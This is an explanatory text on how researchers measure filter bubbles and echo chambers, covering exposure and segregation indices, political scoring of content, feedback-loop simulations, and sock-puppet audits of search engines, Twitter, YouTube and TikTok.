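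Researchers also need to know which side the reader is on. In *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016) had the browsing histories of 50,000 Americans but not their politics, so they inferred each person's side from what they read. They took articles from the most left-leaning and most right-leaning thirds of 100 outlets and treated whichever side a person read less as the opposing one, so opposing exposure could never exceed 50%. A Democrat who read two left and eight right articles would count as a right-leaning reader with 20% opposing exposure, even though 80% of the articles came from the side opposed to their own.

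### The segregation index

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, took a different approach, which needs political labels for people but not for what they read. They adapted an index from research on racial segregation, where its name is the isolation index. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each outlet, find the conservative share of its audience, counting only conservatives and liberals.
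2. For each person, average this share over the outlets they visit. This is the person's conservative exposure.
3. Subtract the average conservative exposure of liberals from that of conservatives.

In symbols, if C(j) and L(j) are the conservative and liberal visits to outlet j, and C and L are the totals over all outlets,

S = Σ [C(j) ÷ C − L(j) ÷ L] × C(j) ÷ (C(j) + L(j))

S is 1 if conservatives visit only Fox News and liberals visit only *The New York Times*, and 0 if everybody visits only CNN.

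The table compares this index with the other measures for a public that is half left-leaning and half right-leaning. It treats all left items as one outlet and all right items as another.

| What people see | Individual entropy | Aggregate entropy | Cross-cutting share | Segregation index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone sees the same 8 left and 2 right items | 0.72 | 0.72 | 20% for the left, 80% for the right | 0 |
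| Everyone sees 8 items from their own side and 2 from the other | 0.72 | 1 | 20% | 0.36 |
| Everyone sees only their own side | 0 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| Everyone sees only the other side | 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Half of each group sees only left items and half only right | 0 | 1 | 0% or 100% | 0 |

The last two rows are unrealistic, but they show that the index measures only whether the two groups see different things, not whose views they see or how narrow each person's exposure is. If each group read only its opponents' views, the index would count them as completely segregated. If a platform assigned people to all-left or all-right feeds by tossing a coin, the index would be 0, even though everyone's exposure would be as narrow as possible.

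Gentzkow and Shapiro applied the index to American news sites in 2009. The average conservative's exposure was 60.6% and the average liberal's was 53.1%, so the index was 7.5 percentage points, or 0.075. It was 1.8 points for broadcast television news, 10.4 for national newspapers and 30.3 for the people respondents trusted. With an index of 7.5 points, if each visitor to a news site met another visitor to that site at random, about 45% of the meetings would be between a liberal and a conservative, against 49% if everyone used a single site.

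Several choices affect the result. Small samples push the index up, because a site with one visitor in the sample has an audience that is either 0% or 100% conservative. Gentzkow and Shapiro corrected for this by leaving each person out when calculating the audience that person was exposed to. Their main index counts visits instead of people, so heavy readers have more influence. They counted no more than one visit per person to each site per day. Counting by the hour would probably have given a higher figure, since people who like a site tend to stay longer.

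Flaxman and colleagues define "segregation" differently, as the typical distance between the political scores of two random readers. A reader's score is the average score of the outlets they read. For opinion articles, this distance was 0.13 when people went directly to a news site, 0.17 when they came through social media and 0.20 when they came through search. These figures are on a different scale from Gentzkow and Shapiro's.

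Surprisingly, exposure to the opposing side was also higher through social media and search. An invented example shows how the gap between readers and their exposure to the opposing side can increase together. Suppose outlets have scores from 0 (left) to 1 (right). When browsing directly, a left-leaning reader visits only an outlet at 0.45 and a right-leaning reader only one at 0.55. They are 0.1 apart, and neither reads the other side. On social media, the left-leaning reader sees four articles at 0.3 and one at 0.6, and the right-leaning reader sees four at 0.7 and one at 0.4. Their averages are now 0.28 apart, but a fifth of what each reads is from the other side. Whether social media made their exposure more or less diverse depends on which measure is used.

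### Giving items a political score

Every political measure except the segregation index needs a score for each item, and errors in these scores carry through to the results.

The easiest method is to classify outlets and articles by their audience. An outlet or article counts as conservative if mostly conservatives read or share it. Flaxman and colleagues estimated what fraction of each outlet's readers had voted Republican by comparing its popularity in Republican and Democratic counties. Their scores correlated at 0.81 with a Pew survey of audiences for 17 outlets, and at 0.82 and 0.77 with two other lists, one of them from Facebook data. These measures agree well on the order of outlets, but less well on the distances between them. Fox News scores 59% in this study and its website 88% in Gentzkow and Shapiro's, while *The New York Times* scores 31% and 40%, so the gap between the two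 outlets is 28 points in the first study and 48 in the second. Part of the reason is that Flaxman and colleagues used votes, while Gentzkow and Shapiro used how people described themselves and left out moderates.

Audience scores can also agree with one another without describing content. Flaxman and colleagues' method put *The Wall Street Journal*, which most people consider conservative, at 39%, to the left of CNN. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis without it. Audience scores are also somewhat circular. If many liberals started reading a conservative columnist, the column's score would move left, and some of their reading would no longer count as cross-cutting.

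Scoring whole outlets adds another error. If liberals read only a website's liberal columns and conservatives read only its conservative ones, the segregation index is 0 when calculated from visits to the site and 1 when calculated from visits to each column. Messing (2023), in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, argues that scores for whole domains hide partisan material on mixed sites such as YouTube and Reddit, and so understate segregation. This point became central to a dispute over Facebook's ranking.

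Expert raters can judge what an article argues, regardless of who reads it. But they are slow and expensive, and Flaxman and colleagues ruled out human labelling for their 1.9 million news and opinion articles. Experts' ratings also depend on where they think the political centre is. Having people with different politics rate the same articles helps to reveal this, although raters who agree can still overlook the same things.

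Text classifiers can handle millions of articles. Some look for phrases that indicate slant, such as "death panel" in the American debate about health care. Flaxman and colleagues note that such phrases identify slant precisely but leave most articles without a score. Other software labels features that are only loosely related to slant. *Informfully Recommenders* (Heitz, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that labels each article's sentiment, finds the politicians and parties it names, and groups articles about the same event. Counting party mentions can miss slant, because a list that mentions every party equally often could still consist entirely of attacks on one of them.

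Even random mistakes bias the results, because they make narrow feeds look diverse. If a classifier mislabels 20% of items in each direction, a feed of ten left items will on average look like eight left and two right, with an apparent cross-cutting share of 20% and an entropy of about 0.72 bits. A feed that really has eight and two will appear to have a cross-cutting share of 32%. If the error rate e is known and is the same for both sides, one can correct the share:

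true share = (measured share − e) ÷ (1 − 2e)

which here gives (0.32 − 0.2) ÷ 0.6 = 0.2. An error rate of 20% is not pessimistic. The frame classifier that Dattawad and colleagues used was wrong more often than that.

Language models can read a whole article and apply a written definition, such as "supports less immigration", which avoids some of the problems with a single left-right scale. But their mistakes may be less random. A model might recognise a newspaper's style and label the article by the paper's reputation, or treat one side's assumptions as neutral. If it labels 20% of left articles as right and never does the reverse, an evenly split feed will look 40% left, and a larger sample won't correct this. Overall agreement with human labels can hide this kind of error, so it helps to check left and right articles separately, with the outlets' names removed. The check needs repeating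 whenever the model or the wording of the instructions changes.

### Shown, seen or read

Researchers also have to decide what counts as an encounter. Messing describes a study of Facebook in which he and two colleagues distinguished between the links a person's friends shared, the links that appeared in the feed, those the person clicked and those they liked. Likes are probably the narrowest of these measures, since people may click on an article to find out what their opponents think but are less likely to endorse it.

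People may not notice every item that appears in their feed, so some researchers count only items that stayed on the screen for a minimum time, or weight items by how long people spent on them. Neither method shows that anyone took in the argument, and measuring time on screen gives extra weight to long articles and slow readers.

AI answers make it matter more whether a study counts only the articles people open or also what they are shown, because people can get the information without clicking. In Lee's experiment, 36.9% of readers with conventional search opened an article mainly about one of the most widely read topics. Among readers who also got AI answers, the figure was 35.1% counting only opened articles and 55.4% counting the displayed answers as well. The average reader's range of topics also grew only when displayed answers were included. Lee's main analysis counts each answer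 as one article, with its topics averaged over the articles it cites. The main results held when each answer counted for half or double that amount.

Position also matters, because people pay more attention to the top of a list. A simple correction gives the first item a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. In the feed of eight and two, the right-wing items then make up 51% of the total weight if they are at the top and 7% if they are at the bottom. The entropy is 1.00 bits in the first case and 0.37 in the second. Lee used the same weights to check whether the order of an answer's citations mattered, and the findings held. These weights are a guess about attention, though, and may fall too steeply for a feed that people scroll through quickly.

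Measured diversity also depends on the period covered. Someone who sees ten left-leaning items on Monday and ten right-leaning items on Tuesday, and nothing else, has an entropy of 0 on each day but 1 bit over the two days.

### Why echo chamber studies disagree

Studies of similar questions about exposure reach different answers. *A systematic review of echo chamber research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 129 studies of echo chambers and filter bubbles. It attributes much of the disagreement to differences in concepts and measurement, along with differences between platforms, countries and political cultures. Studies that look for homophily, people's tendency to connect with others like themselves, often support the echo chamber hypothesis, as do studies using computational methods on social media data. Studies of the content people are exposed to, and surveys of their wider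 media use, tend to challenge it.

This pattern fits what each method counts. A map of who reposts whom mostly records agreement, so it will show separate camps even if everyone also sees plenty from the other side. A survey that includes television and newspapers will find variety that data from one platform can't show. Still, the review can't establish how much of the disagreement comes from the methods, because researchers using different methods often also studied different platforms and populations. Flaxman and colleagues' results are more direct evidence because, for the same readers, one measure indicated more diversity and the other indicated less.

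Some network studies also go against the pattern. *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (2025) used data on who follows whom to measure how many of American voters' online contacts shared their party, and compared this with their neighbourhoods. For both Democrats and Republicans, the neighbourhood was more segregated than the online network, though the network could still consist mostly of like-minded people.

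## Mathematical models and simulations of feedback

A measurement taken on one day can show that a feed is narrow, but not whether the recommender narrowed it. In theory, a recommender narrows a feed through a feedback loop, in which clicks on one round of recommendations become data for the next. People can't click on articles they never saw, so their clicks reflect the recommender's earlier choices as well as their own tastes. A system that doesn't correct for this counts clicks as evidence of taste even when they partly result from what it chose to show.

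### A loop with two topics

Suppose a reader always clicks on 60% of the tax articles in her feed and 40% of the immigration articles. The feed has 100 articles a day, split evenly between the two topics on the first day. After that, the recommender divides the feed in proportion to the previous day's clicks.

| Day | Tax articles shown | Immigration articles shown | Clicks on tax | Clicks on immigration | Tax share of clicks |
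| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 36 | 16 | 69% |
| 3 | 69 | 31 | 42 | 12 | 77% |
| 4 | 77 | 23 | 46 | 9 | 84% |
| 5 | 84 | 16 | 50 | 7 | 88% |

By day 11, 98 of the 100 articles are about taxes, although her tastes are the same as on day 1. The feed narrows because the recommender compares numbers of clicks instead of click rates. On day 5, tax articles get more than seven times as many clicks as immigration articles, but she is only one and a half times as likely to click on a tax article when she sees one. If the recommender divided each topic's clicks by the number of articles shown, it would get 60% for taxes and 40% for immigration every day and could hold the feed at 60 to 40.

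A feed can narrow even when the estimates are correct. A recommender with exact values for both rates, designed only to maximise clicks, would show 100 tax articles, because that brings 60 clicks a day and the 60–40 feed brings 52. Better data would correct the mistake about her taste but wouldn't prevent this narrowing, which comes from maximising clicks.

### Wider for each person, narrower for the market

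In this example the outcome is settled from the start. Chance matters more in a model that Fleder and Hosanagar presented in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009). Customers with similar tastes arrive one after another, and each buys either a white product or a black one. Without recommendations, each would buy white with probability p. The recommender always suggests whichever product has sold more so far, and customers accept the suggestion with probability r, whatever it is. The chance that the next customer buys white is therefore

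p(1 − r) + r while white is ahead, and p(1 − r) while black is ahead.

If p is 0.7 and r is 0.5, these come to 0.85 and 0.35. White's market share would be 70% without the recommender. With it, the share eventually settles at 85% about 73% of the time and at 35% otherwise. In the second case, the product that most customers like less gets 65% of sales because it happened to sell well early on.

When recommendations are weaker, the outcome depends less on chance. With p at 0.9 and r at 0.25, white is more likely than black to be chosen even when black is ahead, so black can't keep a lead and white ends up with 93% of sales. Occasionally the recommender makes sales more even. With p at 0.6 and r at 0.25, white ends at either 70% or 45%, and 45% is closer to an even split than the original 60%. For most values of p and r, however, the recommender makes sales more concentrated on average.

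Fleder and Hosanagar also simulated a market of 50 customers and 50 products, with recommendations from actual collaborative filters. The customers had fixed tastes and initially knew mostly mainstream products, plus a few close to their own taste. A recommendation made them permanently aware of a product and briefly more likely to buy it. In this simulation, each person's range of products could widen while the market as a whole became more concentrated.

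Suppose ten people each read one book a month, all different. A recommender then leads them all to read the same thriller and the same cookbook as well. Each person now reads three books instead of one, but two titles account for two-thirds of all reading, and the effective number of titles across the group falls from 10 to about 6.5. *Online Monoculture and the End of the Niche* (2009), a blog post about the model, addresses the objection that Netflix has introduced people to films they had never heard of. Individual viewers can discover new films this way even as the variety of films watched across all viewers falls.

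In these models too, a recommender's effect on diversity depends on what it is compared with. Fleder and Hosanagar note that diversity can rise when a recommender replaces a best-seller list, because the list favours popular products even more than the recommender does.

### A test at a retailer

In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2017) tested the prediction on real customers. The Canadian website of a large North American retailer randomly assigned 1,138,238 visitors to one of three groups over two weeks in August 2013. About three-quarters saw no recommendations. Of the other two groups, one saw a panel of products that people interested in the same item had also viewed, and the other saw products those people had also bought.

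Both panels made overall sales more concentrated. With the purchase-based panel, the best-selling subcategory accounted for 5.6% of purchases, compared with 2.2% without recommendations. It also shared customers with 61 other subcategories instead of 43, which suggests that people were combining more kinds of product. Niche products sold more than without recommendations, but lost market share because sales of popular products grew even more.

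The evidence on individuals is weaker. Their average Gini coefficients fell by less than 0.0001, and the direction of the change varied between product categories. Most buyers bought only one item, so there was little individual diversity to measure. The pattern was clearer for films, where individual diversity rose and aggregate diversity fell.

This is good evidence that a common type of recommender can concentrate sales, but weaker evidence about the feedback loop. The system updated itself every three days using data from the whole site, where most visitors saw no recommendations, so it probably influenced that data less than it would have if everyone had seen them. It is also uncertain how far any of this applies to political views, since buying a wider range of products is different from encountering a wider range of opinions.

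### Do people become more alike or more separate?

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, tried to isolate the effect of training on clicks that the system had influenced. They simulated 100 users with fixed tastes, each choosing one item per round. The users could judge almost perfectly how much they would enjoy an item, but they favoured items near the top of the list, giving the tenth item about a sixth of the weight of the first.

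Chaney and colleagues trained each recommender in two ways. In one, it was trained once, on 50 rounds in which users saw only new items in random order, then left unchanged. In the other, it was retrained every round on everything users had done so far. The researchers then paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Because people with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, the researchers compared this overlap with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes.

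After a single training, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. With repeated training, it kept growing for every recommender except one that ordered items at random. This difference suggests that the feedback loop caused the growth. The extra overlap didn't make users enjoy their choices more, and those who enjoyed their choices least tended to overlap the most.

Chaney and colleagues conclude that users end up consuming a narrower range of items. Their overlap measure shows users becoming more alike, but not that each user's range narrows, because two people can both read more widely and still overlap more, as in the example of the thriller and the cookbook. Users becoming more alike is almost the opposite of Pariser's fear that everyone would end up in a separate world.

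Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, measured the two outcomes separately. They placed every item on a line of genres and defined

filter bubble effect = variance of users' average positions ÷ average variance within each user's items

Suppose the line runs from 0 (left) to 10 (right). One person reads articles at 3 and 5, and another reads articles at 5 and 7. Their averages, 4 and 6, have a variance of 1, and so do the articles each person reads, so the effect is 1. It falls to 0.25 if the readers move closer together, one reading at 3.5 and 5.5 and the other at 4.5 and 6.5. It also falls to 0.25 if they keep their averages but read more widely, one at 2 and 6 and the other at 4 and 8. A reduced filter bubble can therefore mean that each person reads more varied articles, or only that different people's reading has become more similar.

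Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users who consumed one item in each of 100 rounds. Genres were arranged along a line, and each user had a fixed favourite. Users wanted high-quality items close to their favourite genre, but they could only estimate quality and closeness, and they used recommendations as extra evidence. Three recommenders based on past consumption mainly made users more alike. They moved users' average consumption closer together, which weakened the filter bubble, but had little effect on the range of genres the average user consumed. Most users had tastes near the middle of the line, so items there were consumed most and recommended most strongly, which drew in users with unusual tastes. The findings also held when tastes clustered around two points instead of one, which is closer to a divided electorate.

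A recommender that revealed every item's true genre and quality instead strengthened the filter bubble, because users could find good items close to their own tastes. If this carries over to real platforms, recommenders with better information about people should produce stronger filter bubbles and less sameness between users.

### Narrowing without a recommender

People may also narrow their own range without recommendations. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) models users who pick 20 items out of 200 and learn from each item about others like it. In one example, a user initially expects every item to be worth 0. If she tries one and finds it worth 0.5, she then expects 0.25 from similar items and 0.125 from a more distant one, so she picks something similar. If the first item is worth −0.5 instead, the distant one looks better. But if she dislikes risk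 enough, she will still choose something similar, because she is more certain of its value.

Adding a recommender to this model widens each person's range and makes people more alike. The recommender is given each item's general appeal from the start, so it doesn't have to infer people's tastes from clicks that its own recommendations have influenced. Much of the disagreement between this model and the two-topic loop comes from that assumption, because the recommender here gives users new information, while the one in the two-topic loop mostly bases its recommendations on their own past behaviour.

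### Simulations from 2025 and 2026

An increase in the diversity of what individuals consume may not last. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulated the feedback loop with data from online retail and music streaming, varying how often users adopted recommendations. At the end of the simulations, users who adopted more could appear to have more diverse consumption, but following a single adoption rate over time showed that this gain was temporary. For instance, frequent adopters might go from five genres to eight and then back to six, while others stay at five. A comparison at the end would still show frequent adopters with the wider range, even though that range was shrinking. A two-week test at a retailer could easily miss such a reversal, and *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) lists short observation periods among the main limits of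 online experiments.

Other recent work uses a language model as the recommender. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had three language models reorder the 30 videos that YouTube recommended after each of 9,848 short stretches of real viewing by 97 Americans. When instructed only to personalise, the models narrowed the range of political leanings near the top of the list. Two of the three also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up for people who had watched such material before. When also instructed to broaden the list and demote those videos, all three models substantially reduced exposure to them, and the lists still matched viewers' interests better than YouTube's own order did.

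Nobody watched the reordered lists, so this study needs no assumptions about how users respond, but it also has no feedback loop. It measures the effect of a language model's reordering in one round and does not test whether repetition would amplify that effect.

Language models can also simulate users by choosing from each list in the role of an assigned person. This allows much richer behaviour than a simple click formula, but it assumes that the model's choices reflect boredom, curiosity or annoyance when a real person's would. A researcher would have to check this assumption against real people before trusting the result.

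### What changes the answer

Simulations can show that a mechanism is possible and under what conditions. Researchers can also use them to compare the same world with and without a recommender, which experiments can't fully do. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues point out in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (2024) that people in a control group may still be affected indirectly by recommendations, through the choices of those who received them. But no simulation can show that the mechanism operates on Facebook or YouTube, because that depends on facts about the platform that modellers usually have to assume, such as how often people follow recommendations and whether the company corrects for its own influence.

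Small changes to the assumptions can stop the two-topic loop or even reverse it. Suppose the recommender explores by splitting 20 of the 100 places evenly between the topics, regardless of clicks. The feed then settles at about 76 tax articles instead of heading towards 100. If instead the reader gets bored, and their click rate for taxes drops by one percentage point for every tax article above 50, the feed stops at 70 tax articles.

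Drifting preferences have the opposite effect. Suppose a reader likes both topics equally, but her first feed happens to have 55 tax articles. If her tastes are fixed, the number stays at 55. But if each tax article above 50 makes her half a percentage point more likely to click on taxes and half a point less likely to click on immigration, the feed has 81 tax articles by day 6. If her first feed had happened to favour immigration, she would have drifted towards that instead. In the models by Fleder and Hosanagar, Chaney, Anwar and Aridor, users' underlying tastes never change, so this drift cannot occur. Other studies do let preferences shift. Albert and colleagues describe one by Jiang and colleagues that varied the size and growth of the stock of recommendable items to limit how extreme users' preferences became.

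The loop can also run towards the other side's views, if anger at opponents is what gets people to click.

Finally, most people have sources outside the feed. If the feed supplies half of what our reader sees and the rest is split evenly between taxes and immigration, a quarter of her articles will be about immigration even when the feed shows only taxes. Chaney and colleagues roughly account for outside sources by mixing new items into every list, while Anwar and colleagues assume a single platform. Outside sources may not be fully independent of the recommender, however. In a Spotify experiment described in Holtz's *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, personalised recommendations also appeared to change what people played elsewhere in the app.

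## Audits with test accounts

Auditors test a real recommender from outside, usually without the company's help, whereas modellers have to assume how one works. Auditors create accounts that differ in one respect, such as location or viewing history, and record what each one is shown for the same query or on the same page. If the accounts are otherwise identical, that one respect should account for any consistent variation in the results. Researchers often call these accounts "sock puppets", and most are bots.

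### Separating personalisation from noise

Two people who type the same query can get different results for reasons unrelated to who they are. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of a 2013 paper, lists several. Search engines constantly update their indexes, their data centres don't always hold the same version, and they test changes on some users. Google also took the previous query into account. After a search for "hawaii", a search from Boston for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters brought up shops in Hawaii as well as Boston. This effect disappeared after about ten minutes.

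Hannák and colleagues therefore made all their accounts send each query at the same moment, to the same Google address, and wait 11 minutes before the next one. To measure the noise that remained, they gave one account in each experiment an identical twin. Any difference between the twins must be noise, so

personalisation = difference between test account and control − difference between control and its twin

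Suppose 17% of results differ between the test account and the control, and 5% differ between the control and an identical second control. Personalisation then explains 12 percentage points of the difference. Without the second control, it would seem to explain all 17.

### Search and news

With this method, Hannák and colleagues ran 120 queries a day for 30 days in 2012 and 2013. They varied the accounts' age, gender, browser, location, past searches, past clicks and browsing history. On both Google and Bing, only location and being logged in made a measurable difference to the results. They measured the overlap between two pages of results with the same formula Chaney and colleagues used for pairs of users, in which identical sets score 1. Pages for Google accounts in different US states had an average overlap of 0.91, so most differed by one result or none. Logging in to Google changed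 the order of the results but not which ones appeared.

One of their tests set up conditions close to the filter bubble that Pariser described. Ten accounts were each assigned a news site, such as Fox News. Each account ran six news queries four times a day for a month and clicked on its assigned site whenever it appeared in the top ten results. Neither Google nor Bing moved the site up in response, so the clicks created no feedback loop.

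In the same study, 200 real Google users ran searches while new accounts ran the same searches. After noise was subtracted, 11.7% of the real users' results differed because of personalisation. Most of these differences came from location, with users in different places seeing different branches of the same shop, for example.

Like Pariser's "Egypt" searches, these figures show that results differ, but not that they are narrow. The negative findings are more informative, because if past clicks don't change the results, they can't narrow them.

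Haim, Graefe and Brosius (2018) ran two exploratory studies of Google News, one of personalisation inferred from behaviour and one of personalisation that users set themselves. They found that inferred personalisation had only small effects on the diversity of content, and they found no other support for the filter bubble. But Google News over-represented some outlets and under-represented others that were popular. Comparing accounts with each other can't reveal this imbalance because it affects every account, so auditors also need an outside reference point, such as how many people visit each outlet.

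Both studies are old, and Hannák and colleagues warned that their findings might hold only for a short time. Google's AI answers, which can now draw on a user's email and photos, would be much harder to audit because a new test account has no email history. Language models also tend to word an answer differently each time, so even two identical accounts would probably get answers that differ a lot.

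### Random behaviour on Twitter

A social media feed depends on whom an account follows and what it does, so auditors have to decide how their bots will behave, whereas a search audit needs little more than a list of queries. In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (2021), Chen, Pacheco and colleagues made their bots behave at random. For almost five months in 2019, 15 of these "drifters" liked, shared, replied and followed on Twitter, with no ability to tell liberal posts from conservative ones. They were designed to differ only in the first account they followed. Three drifters started with each of five news sources, from *The Nation* on the left to *Breitbart News* on the right, and then followed ten accounts connected to that source.

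An account with no political preferences can end up in an echo chamber simply because of whom it follows first. Drifters that began on the right stayed there, in dense networks whose members tended to follow each other, and almost 15% of the links in their feeds led to low-credibility sites. Those that began on the left moved towards the centre.

Chen and colleagues tested whether Twitter's feed added a bias of its own by comparing the political leaning of posts in a drifter's feed with that of posts by the accounts it followed. This is roughly a comparison of exposure with inventory. They found no strong or consistent difference. However, they collected the feeds through Twitter's programming interface, which did not provide the personalised ranking that people saw in the app, so the result is weak evidence about that ranking. The groups were also tiny. In the centre-right group, one of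 the three drifters moved left after happening to follow CNN.

### Copying real viewers on YouTube

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) used bots that copied the behaviour of real people. Random behaviour is politically neutral, but it doesn't reflect how people use a platform.

The comparisons in earlier audits could make a recommender seem to increase partisan viewing when it had reduced it. Suppose a bot clicks only on recommendations and 30% of what it watches is highly partisan. If a person with the same history would have gone on to watch 50% partisan videos, following the recommendations has reduced the partisan share. An auditor therefore needs to know both what the bot watches and what the person would have watched.

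The histories came from a panel of American desktop users. Hosseinmardi and colleagues chose 125 of them, each 120 videos long. Of these, 32 were centrist and 93 included substantial far-right viewing, a type that made up only about 1% of all histories in the sample. For each history, four bots watched the first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. They then separated for another 60:

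- One continued to copy the person.
- One always took the top recommendation in the sidebar.
- One picked at random from the first 30 sidebar recommendations.
- One picked at random from the first 15 videos on the homepage.

On average, the three bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for centrist viewers. It grew with the number of far-right videos in the first 60, and a smaller experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results. The researchers scored each channel's partisanship on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08, on which anything above 0.16 counted as far right. Each additional far-right video in the first half widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so twenty more would widen it by 0.04 to 0.06, or half to three-quarters of a standard deviation. The gap stayed about the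 same over the second 60 videos, which is evidence against the idea that each recommendation leads viewers to slightly more partisan videos.

In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to copying a centrist viewer. Within about 30 videos, their sidebar recommendations looked like those of someone who had never watched far-right material, whether the bots had first watched 30 far-right videos or 120. The homepage's average partisanship also levelled off after roughly 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared after 90, and the decline was more gradual for bots with a longer far-right history.

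This study is the best of the YouTube evidence, but it only compares choosing for oneself on YouTube with following its suggestions blindly. The bots copied the histories of people who were already using YouTube with its recommender. Those histories partly reflect earlier recommendations, so they can't show what people would have watched without any.

Real viewers don't choose suggested videos at random. If 3 of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far-right, a bot that picks at random will choose one of them a tenth of the time, while a committed viewer might choose one every time. A list can therefore be moderate on average and still include enough far-right videos for such a viewer. The average score also doesn't measure variety, since a score of zero could come from watching only centrist videos or an even mix of left and right.

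For practical reasons, the study also compressed months of viewing into two or three days of bot activity and gave every video its channel's score. YouTube had made large changes in 2019 to reduce recommendations of borderline material, so these results, from early 2023, can't show whether earlier accusations against it were right.

### TikTok in the 2024 US election

TikTok chooses the next video in its "For You" feed, so a bot has fewer decisions to make. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) set up 21 new accounts a week between April and November 2024. Each had its own phone and a faked location in New York, Texas or Georgia. Eighteen of the 21 first watched up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels, and the other three did not. For the next six days, all 21 watched whatever the feed offered.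 Three language models labelled the political stance of the 23% of distinct videos that had English transcripts.

Both Democratic and Republican accounts got more like-minded material than the accounts with no political history, so TikTok personalised by politics, though not equally for the two parties. Republican accounts got about 11.5% more like-minded material than Democratic ones, and Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more cross-cutting material than Republican ones.

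Most of that second gap came from videos attacking the account's own party, which made up 14.2% for Democratic accounts and 5.8% for Republican ones. Videos in favour of the other party were rare for both groups, at 2.9% for Democratic accounts and 2.3% for Republican ones. Measured by cross-cutting share, the Democratic accounts had the more diverse feeds, but someone who sees many videos insulting Democrats may still hear very little of the case for Republican policies.

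The cause of the skew is unclear. Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models in which recommendations depended only on visible popularity, such as likes, comments and follower counts, and none accounted for the size of the skew. A more troublesome possible explanation is that the two groups of accounts started with different kinds of channels. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels used for the first step belonged to officeholders, while the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators. TikTok might therefore have been responding to a taste for politicians or influencers, and not only to party. In *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, a post about the study, the researchers acknowledge that the experiment "inherited some of that imbalance" from the real supply of partisan videos.

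Many of the accounts also failed, and only 323 of 567 runs made it into the analysis. An earlier version of the paper, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), lists internet outages and TikTok's bot detection among the reasons. Tighter bot detection ended the data collection a week after the election. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers matched Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week, compared the same number of videos from each, and dropped pairs with fewer than 150. All this evidence comes from accounts in their first week, with stated ages of 22 to 24, so the skew could be larger or smaller for people who have used TikTok for years.

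Other auditors varied an account's interest in news instead of its party. Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, ran about 200 accounts with different interests around the same election. The accounts watched more than 217,000 different videos. *How candidates evoke identity and issues on TikTok* (2025) also used about 200 accounts. Some followed ten lifestyle influencers and two news channels, some six of each, and some two influencers and ten news channels. Campaign posts reached every group, apparently because they were popular, but accounts that followed more news channels saw more of them. The researchers call this evidence rudimentary, but it suggests that people who show little interest in politics get less of it from either side, a kind of narrowing that comparisons of Democrats with Republicans would miss.

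### Counting accounts or counting videos

The 323 TikTok accounts in the Nature-published audit received 284,093 recommendations. Recommendations to the same account are not independent, so the sample size is effectively smaller than 284,093. If TikTok happens to start recommending mostly conservative videos to one account, hundreds of that account's videos will be conservative for the same reason.

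In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) used public view counts instead of test accounts to test whether TikTok was holding back one side of a dispute. For most of April 2026, they recorded the view counts of 2,753 videos every hour, from 67 accounts chosen to represent both sides of three issues.

For videos about Israel and Palestine, the researchers tested the gap in views per follower between the two sides in three ways. When they treated every hourly reading as a separate observation, chance would produce a gap as large as the one they found less than once in 10¹⁴⁶ tries. When they counted each video once, the probability was about 4 in 10,000. When they counted each account once, it was 81%, which is no evidence of a gap. Videos about Donald Trump followed the same pattern.

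The hourly figure is misleading because one reading of a video's views almost completely determines the next. A standard formula estimates how many independent observations such data are worth:

effective sample = readings ÷ [1 + (readings per video − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between readings of the same video. Ibrahim and Girmay had 173,050 readings of 940 relevant videos, or about 184 per video, and ρ was 0.98. The formula gives 173,050 ÷ 180, or about 960, which is close to the number of videos. Those videos came from only a few dozen accounts.

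The researchers also shuffled the political labels among the accounts at random, so that any gap between the two groups had to be due to chance. The hourly method still produced a significant gap 95% of the time, compared with 4% for the account method. This shows convincingly that the hourly result was spurious, but it is weaker evidence that TikTok treats both sides equally, because the study had so few accounts that it could rule out only fairly large differences.

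Audits with test accounts can also overstate their certainty by treating related observations as independent. Chen and colleagues tested for bias in Twitter's feed by comparing daily averages, but the data came from only three drifters, and collecting data for more days doesn't make up for having so few accounts. In the TikTok election audit, the tests that compared the percentages of attack videos treated each video as independent, which exaggerates their certainty. But attacks on Democrats also stood out in a regression that allowed for videos coming from the same account and week, so that finding doesn't depend on the mistake.

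### AI agents as test users

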